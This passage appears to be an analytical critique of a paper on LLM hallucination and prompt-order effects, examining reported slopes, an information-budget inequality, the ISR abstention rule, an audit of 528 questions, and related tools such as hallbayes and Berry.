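One comparison in the paper seems to be mislabelled. It lists the log-loss for the "best single" order as 0.3707 nats for Qwen, against 0.2666 for the average prediction. But the best of 16 orders for each question cannot do worse than the average prediction, because at least one order must give the answer a probability at least as high as the mean. The two figures differ by 0.1041, exactly the reported gain, and the Llama figures also differ by their reported gain. The "best single" figures are therefore almost certainly the average log-loss of a single order. If so, they are not evidence that averaging beats the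 best order.

### A slope too steep for probabilities

A more serious problem is that the slope for Qwen is too large to be possible. From 3 to 60 chunks, ln *n* increases by about 3.0, so a slope of 0.377 implies that the average distance from the mean rose by 1.13. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so their average distance from their mean cannot exceed 0.5, which it reaches only if half the predictions are 0 and half are 1.

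The reported slope is impossible on the scale that the paper describes, even though a fitted line need not pass through every point. The steepest possible slope is about 0.27, which would require a distance of 0 for all the shorter lists and 0.5 for all the longer ones.

Llama's slope implies a rise of 0.44, which is possible but hard to reconcile with the tiny gain from averaging. The mean gain is 0.0098 nats, so Pinsker's inequality, which uses KL divergence to bound differences in probability, limits the average distance across all the questions to 0.14. The slope could fit that limit only if most questions had few chunks.

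The final paper does not explain the scale. Its appendix labels both slopes as probabilities and sets them beside much smaller figures for other models:

| Model | Slope labeled as probability | Slope in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 0.377 | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.147 | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0047 | 0.244 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.0082 | 0.183 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.0035 | – |

The most likely explanation is that the first two slopes are actually in log-odds, which have no upper limit. They would then be close to the log-odds slopes for Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4.1-mini. This is a guess based on the size of the numbers, and another scaling error could produce the same pattern.

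The answer affects how the results apply to larger models. Chlon and colleagues say that the probability slopes are smaller in larger models, partly because of the logistic curve. When a model is nearly certain, a shift in log-odds barely changes the probability. Lowering the log-odds by 1 reduces a probability of 0.5 to 0.27, but reduces 0.99 only to 0.97. If the first two slopes are in log-odds, however, the table has no probability slopes for the small models, so it does not show that theirs are steeper.

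For the three larger models, the effect looks small either way. Their slopes imply that going from 3 to 60 chunks increases the average distance from the mean by 1 to 2.5 percentage points. A change of that size would rarely turn a yes into a no, though order could matter much more than average for a few questions.

The original scripts or the individual predictions would settle the question of scale. The paper says that a public release should include the scripts, the processed data and the tools that built the dataset, but does not link to one. Chlon's public code repository now opens with *Berry*, a tool that checks claims for coding assistants. No other group appears to have repeated Experiment 1. The problems with Experiment 1 do not automatically extend to the paper's other two experiments, because neither uses the slope. One varied the amount of supporting evidence, and the other tested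 a rule for when to abstain.

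## The rule for deciding whether the evidence is sufficient

Chlon and colleagues use their theory to decide whether a model should answer or abstain. Their rule compares the information available for an answer with the information needed for a reliable one. The mathematics behind the rule is correct, but the rule as printed depends on knowing the right answer, and it gives the wrong decision in some simple cases.

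### The information-budget inequality

Let *P* be the correct probabilities of the possible outcomes, and let *S*(π) be the model's probabilities when the evidence is in order π. The information budget is the KL divergence KL(*P* ‖ *S*(π)), averaged over the orders.

Now take one event, such as "the evidence supports the claim". Its correct probability is *p*, and the model gives it an average probability of *q̄*. The inequality is

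budget ≥ *p* ln(*p*/*q̄*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q̄*)).

The right-hand side is the KL divergence for a single yes-or-no event. The proof has two steps:

1. Average the predictions. By Jensen's inequality, the average of −ln *S*(π) for every outcome is at least −ln of the average prediction. Multiplying by the correct probabilities and adding up the outcomes shows that the budget is at least KL(*P* ‖ *S̄*), where *S̄* is the average prediction. In the appendicitis example, the budget is 0.130 nats and the divergence of the average prediction is 0.038.
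2. Merge the outcomes into two groups, one where the event happens and one where it does not. Merging cannot increase a KL divergence, a rule called the data-processing inequality. It holds because Σ *a* ln(*a*/*b*) is never less than (Σ *a*) ln(Σ *a*/Σ *b*) for positive numbers *a* and *b*, and this applies to each group separately.

As an example of the second step, suppose the correct probabilities are 0.8 for Tahiti, 0.1 for Biarritz and 0.1 for Hossegor, while the average prediction gives them 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1. The divergence is 0.39 nats. Merging the two French towns into "not Tahiti" lowers it to 0.33.

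Chlon and colleagues acknowledge that both steps are standard and present the application as their contribution. The inequality gives a lower bound on the information needed to raise an event's probability from *q̄* to *p*. It does not show that an answer is reliable whenever the budget exceeds that bound.

### Bits-to-Trust, Risk-of-Hallucination and the ratio

A user of the rule first chooses a target reliability *r*, such as 95 percent. The paper then defines three measures:

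- Bits-to-Trust (B2T) is the minimum budget for reaching the target from the lowest probability that any order produced, *q*ₘᵢₙ. It equals *r* ln(*r*/*q*ₘᵢₙ) + (1 − *r*) ln((1 − *r*)/(1 − *q*ₘᵢₙ)), in nats despite its name.
- Risk-of-Hallucination (RoH) is 1 minus the highest probability of success that the inequality allows, given the measured budget and the average probability *q̄*.
- The Information Sufficiency Ratio (ISR) is the budget divided by B2T. The system answers if the ratio is at least 1, and otherwise abstains or looks for more evidence.

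For a target of 95 percent and a budget of 2 nats, the measures are as follows if every order gives the same starting probability:

| Starting probability | B2T | ISR | RoH | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 3.519 nats | 0.57 | 33% | Abstain |
| 0.10 | 1.994 nats | 1.00 | 5% | Answer |
| 0.30 | 0.963 nats | 2.08 | 0% | Answer |

For the first row, B2T is 0.95 ln(0.95/0.02) + 0.05 ln(0.05/0.98), or 3.668 − 0.149. When the starting probability is low, each further tenfold drop in it adds about 2.2 nats to B2T.

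Two of the terms are easy to misread. RoH is the smallest risk compatible with the budget, not an estimate of the risk, so the real risk can be higher. In the printed procedure, the "starting" probability comes from prompts that already contain all the evidence, in different orders, so it is not the model's probability without the evidence.

### Replacing distractors with supporting evidence

Experiment 2 tests whether more evidence reduces hallucination when the prompt stays the same length. Every prompt had four chunks of evidence, and Chlon and colleagues randomly chose whether none, one, two or three of them supported the answer. Going from none to three had these effects:

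| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Share of questions answered | +37.5 points |
| Accuracy on attempted answers | +45.6 points |
| Hallucination rate | −17.6 points |
| Estimated information budget | about −1.1 nats |

Because the assignment was random, this is good evidence that the mix of chunks affects hallucination. But each supporting chunk replaced one that did not support the answer, so the experiment cannot separate the benefit of adding evidence from the benefit of removing distractors.

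The experiment is also weaker evidence about the budget, because the researchers varied the chunks and not the budget, as they acknowledge. In their main analysis, hallucination was 12.7 points lower for each one-nat decrease in the budget, and a check with Llama 3.1 8B gave 11 points. They also used the number of supporting chunks as an instrumental variable to estimate the effect of the budget itself. That method works only if the chunks affect hallucination solely through the budget, which the experiment cannot establish.

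It is more puzzling that the budget fell by 0.375 nats with every supporting chunk, since the rule treats a large budget as a reason to answer. The budget rises with evidence according to the first version of the paper, but falls according to the published version.

The fall makes sense if the budget is the log-loss on the right answer, because good evidence raises that answer's probability and so lowers its log-loss. A drop of 1.1 nats means the probability roughly tripled. But such a budget measures the information the model still lacks. *When AI fails, and why*, a page from Leon Chlon's nonprofit research lab, Hassana Labs, says almost the opposite, describing the top half of the ratio as the bits the evidence supplies.

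### An audit of 528 questions

Experiment 3 tested the rule on 528 held-out questions. The researchers used a Gemma 2 9B model they had fine-tuned on questions from four of the five collections, and gave it the evidence for each test question in six orders. They fixed the threshold, the orders and a cap of 6 nats on each order's contribution to the budget before scoring, so they could not adjust these settings to improve the result.

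| Measure | Result | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Abstentions | 24.1% | 20.6–27.9% |
| Hallucination rate | – | 0.0–0.7% |
| Accuracy on attempted answers | 80.5% | 76.8–83.8% |
| Decisions that agreed with the label | 96.2% | 94.3–97.5% |

The paper defines hallucination rate and accuracy differently and notes that they need not coincide. The hallucination rate counts answers that fail a yes-or-no test, while accuracy counts answers that are right for the original task. A hallucination rate below 1 percent can therefore occur alongside wrong answers on nearly 20 percent of attempts.

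The test might be whether the evidence is sufficient. If the evidence clearly places the surfing in Tahiti and the model answers "Biarritz", the answer is wrong, but attempting one was justified. This reading is plausible because the paper's appendix describes the labels in Experiment 1 as being about sufficiency. However, its account of the audit refers to the probability of "the correct outcome", so it is not certain which test the researchers used.

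The model answered about 401 questions and abstained on 127. About 323 of its answers were right and 78 were wrong, and many of the wrong ones would still be hallucinations in the broader sense. The headline figure of 0.0 to 0.7 percent therefore does not mean that users would see fewer than one wrong answer in 100.

The paper defines the rate as a share of answered questions, but the interval also fits zero failures out of all 528 questions. For the 401 questions that the model answered, the upper limit would be 0.9 percent. The difference barely changes the result, but it adds to the uncertainty about what the researchers counted.

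The results changed little with other settings. Agreement with the labels was 94.7 percent with three orders and 97.1 percent with 12, and it was between 95.1 and 97.5 percent when the cap was 4 or 8 nats. Still, this is one audit of one model, which had been fine-tuned on material from most of the same collections. Chlon and colleagues do not claim that the threshold works for every model, and they list tests of larger and untuned models as future work.

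### Testing the printed rule

The audit used each question's correct label as the reference, so the budget was the average of −ln *q* over the orders, where *q* is the probability the model assigned to that label. Calculating this budget for a new question requires already knowing the answer.

Even with the label, the formulas give strange decisions. The table applies them to cases in which every order gives the right answer the same probability, with a target of 95 percent:

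| Probability of the right answer | Budget | B2T | ISR | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 3.912 | 3.519 | 1.11 | Answer |
| 0.30 | 1.204 | 0.963 | 1.25 | Answer |
| 0.90 | 0.105 | 0.017 | 6.31 | Answer |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.041 | 0.24 | Abstain |

Under the rule, a model should answer when it is almost certainly wrong and abstain when it is almost certainly right. With the cap of 6 nats, it should answer at every probability from about 0.15 percent to 98.1 percent.

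The result at 0.02 follows from the label. The budget is the information needed to go from 0.02 to certainty, while B2T is the information needed to reach only 95 percent. Reaching certainty takes more information, so the ratio of the budget to B2T exceeds 1 however poor the model's own prediction is.

The result at 0.99 has a different cause. B2T measures the distance to 95 percent in either direction, so it is above zero even for a model that has already passed the target. Setting B2T to zero in that case would easily fix this, but the rule would then return "answer" almost every time the orders agreed.

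Disagreement between orders can make the rule abstain. Suppose five orders give the right answer a probability of 0.9 and the sixth gives it 0.02. The budget is then 0.74 nats, B2T is still 3.519 because it uses the lowest probability, and the ratio is 0.21, so the rule abstains even though five of the six orders favor the right answer. If all six orders gave the right answer a probability of 0.02, the rule would return "answer", so it would miss a consistent error, as semantic entropy does.

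Disagreement may explain many of the abstentions in the audit. Averaging over orders improved the log-loss there by 0.82 nats per question, about eight times the gain for Qwen2-7B in Experiment 1.

The researchers may also have run something other than the printed formula. A table in the appendix lists budgets that rise from 0.83 nats at an average probability of 0 to 2.95 nats at a probability of 1, where the log-loss formula would give a budget of 0. The decisions in the table are also more sensible, with refusals at the two lowest probabilities and answers at the others. The table must come from a different calculation or a different definition of the probability.

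The audit cannot show how well the rule would work without the labels, because the rule's calculation may have used them. Chlon and colleagues argue that the rule is not circular, because 3.8 percent of its decisions disagreed with the labels. This means the rule does not simply repeat the labels, but a calculation can use a label without always matching it. The public README for *Berry* does not list the scripts that would show which budget the researchers calculated.

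### No comparison with simpler rules

The paper reports no comparison between its rule and other ways of deciding when to abstain. An obvious alternative is to average the model's probabilities over the same six orders and answer only if the highest average exceeds a threshold. This needs no label or extra model runs. A fair test would set the threshold on separate questions so that both methods abstained equally often, then compare the accuracy of their answers.

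Chlon and colleagues reply that their method has a different purpose, to reject questions when the evidence is inadequate. But the rule as printed does not reject a question when every prompt order leads to the same wrong answer.

### Where the reference could come from

In actual use, according to the paper, the reference would come from a rule, a test or some other verifier. Chlon and colleagues give three cases:

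- For a yes-or-no decision, such as approving or denying a request, a rules engine or a database supplies the correct decision before the model answers.
- For a multiple-choice question, a tool supplies the correct option before the model answers.
- For computer code or a database query, the model writes a draft first, and a program then checks it, for instance by running tests on the code.

Many open-ended questions about documents have no reference available before they are answered. A second language model can act as the judge, but only after someone has measured how reliable its judgments are.

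This resolves the objection that the label is unavailable, but if a database already holds the correct decision, a program can report it without using the language model. The first two cases would be useful mainly for checking a model's behavior, or when a separate policy requires the model to agree with the database.

Checking drafts is a more realistic use, because running tests on code is much easier than writing it. But the printed procedure fails here too. Suppose a draft fails its tests after a second model gave it a 99 percent chance of passing. The reference is 0, so the budget is −ln 0.01, or 4.6 nats. B2T is 0.041, so the ratio is over 100 and the rule releases the draft. Releasing only drafts that pass their tests would be simpler and safer.

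A verifier might also return a probability instead of a verdict. If the model gives the same probability for every prompt order, and that probability is below both 95 percent and the verifier's, the ratio reaches 1 exactly when the verifier's probability reaches 95 percent, so the rule depends only on whether the verifier is sure enough.

### The software that people could run

The first software released with the theory, called hallbayes, avoids the label by using a different budget. According to SourcePulse's project summary, *hallbayes*, the program compares the full prompt with weakened versions of it. It weakens the prompt by removing some of the evidence or, if there is none, by masking names, numbers and titles. The "starting" probability comes from these weakened prompts, which fits the idea of information supplied by evidence much better than the paper's formula does.

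However, the software normally measures whether the model answers or refuses, not whether the answer is right. A document containing a false answer could therefore produce a large budget by making the model more likely to answer.

In deepset's *Calculating a Hallucination Score with the OpenAIChatGenerator*, the company behind the Haystack toolkit for building language-model applications shows what the method printed for GPT-4o:

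| Question about the Nobel Prize in Physics | Budget | B2T | ISR | Risk shown | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 winners, no evidence | 8.21 | 1.89 | 4.33 | 0.000 | Answer |
| 2019 winners, with a press release naming them | 12.00 | 1.89 | 6.33 | 0.541 | Answer |
| 2022 winners, with evidence only about 2019 and Nikola Tesla | 0.00 | 1.89 | 0.00 | 1.000 | Refuse |

All three decisions are reasonable, and both answers about 2019 are correct. But the risk rose from 0 to 54 percent when the prompt included the evidence, even though the ratio also rose.

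Under the formulas, with a 95 percent target, a B2T of 1.89 corresponds to a lowest starting probability of one in nine. A risk of 0.541 with a budget of 12 nats corresponds to an average starting probability of about one in a trillion. The lowest of several probabilities cannot be higher than their average, so the program probably put a floor under one of these figures and not the other. If it had left both at one in a trillion, B2T would have been about 26 nats and the ratio 0.46, and the program would have refused to give a correct answer.

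According to SourcePulse, the program may also refuse arithmetic questions. Masking the numbers may not much change how likely the model is to answer, because it still recognizes the pattern. The measured budget is therefore small even when the model can do the sum.

Haystack's developers did not adopt the feature into their main product, and deepset has archived the package that contained it. Chlon's lab, Hassana Labs, has also moved on to *pythea*, a later collection of tools. One of them deletes the evidence an answer cites and measures the change in the model's confidence. If the confidence does not change, the tool treats the citation as decorative. This resembles the test of replacing "Tahiti" with "Fiji", and it needs no correct label. It shows whether the evidence affected the answer but does not check that the answer is true.

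*Berry* compares claims with the evidence cited for them. It needs access to individual token probabilities, so as of its March 2026 documentation it could not use Anthropic's models as the checker. Hassana Labs also reports that the answer-or-abstain rule rejected 10 to 20 percent of good claims in later tests.
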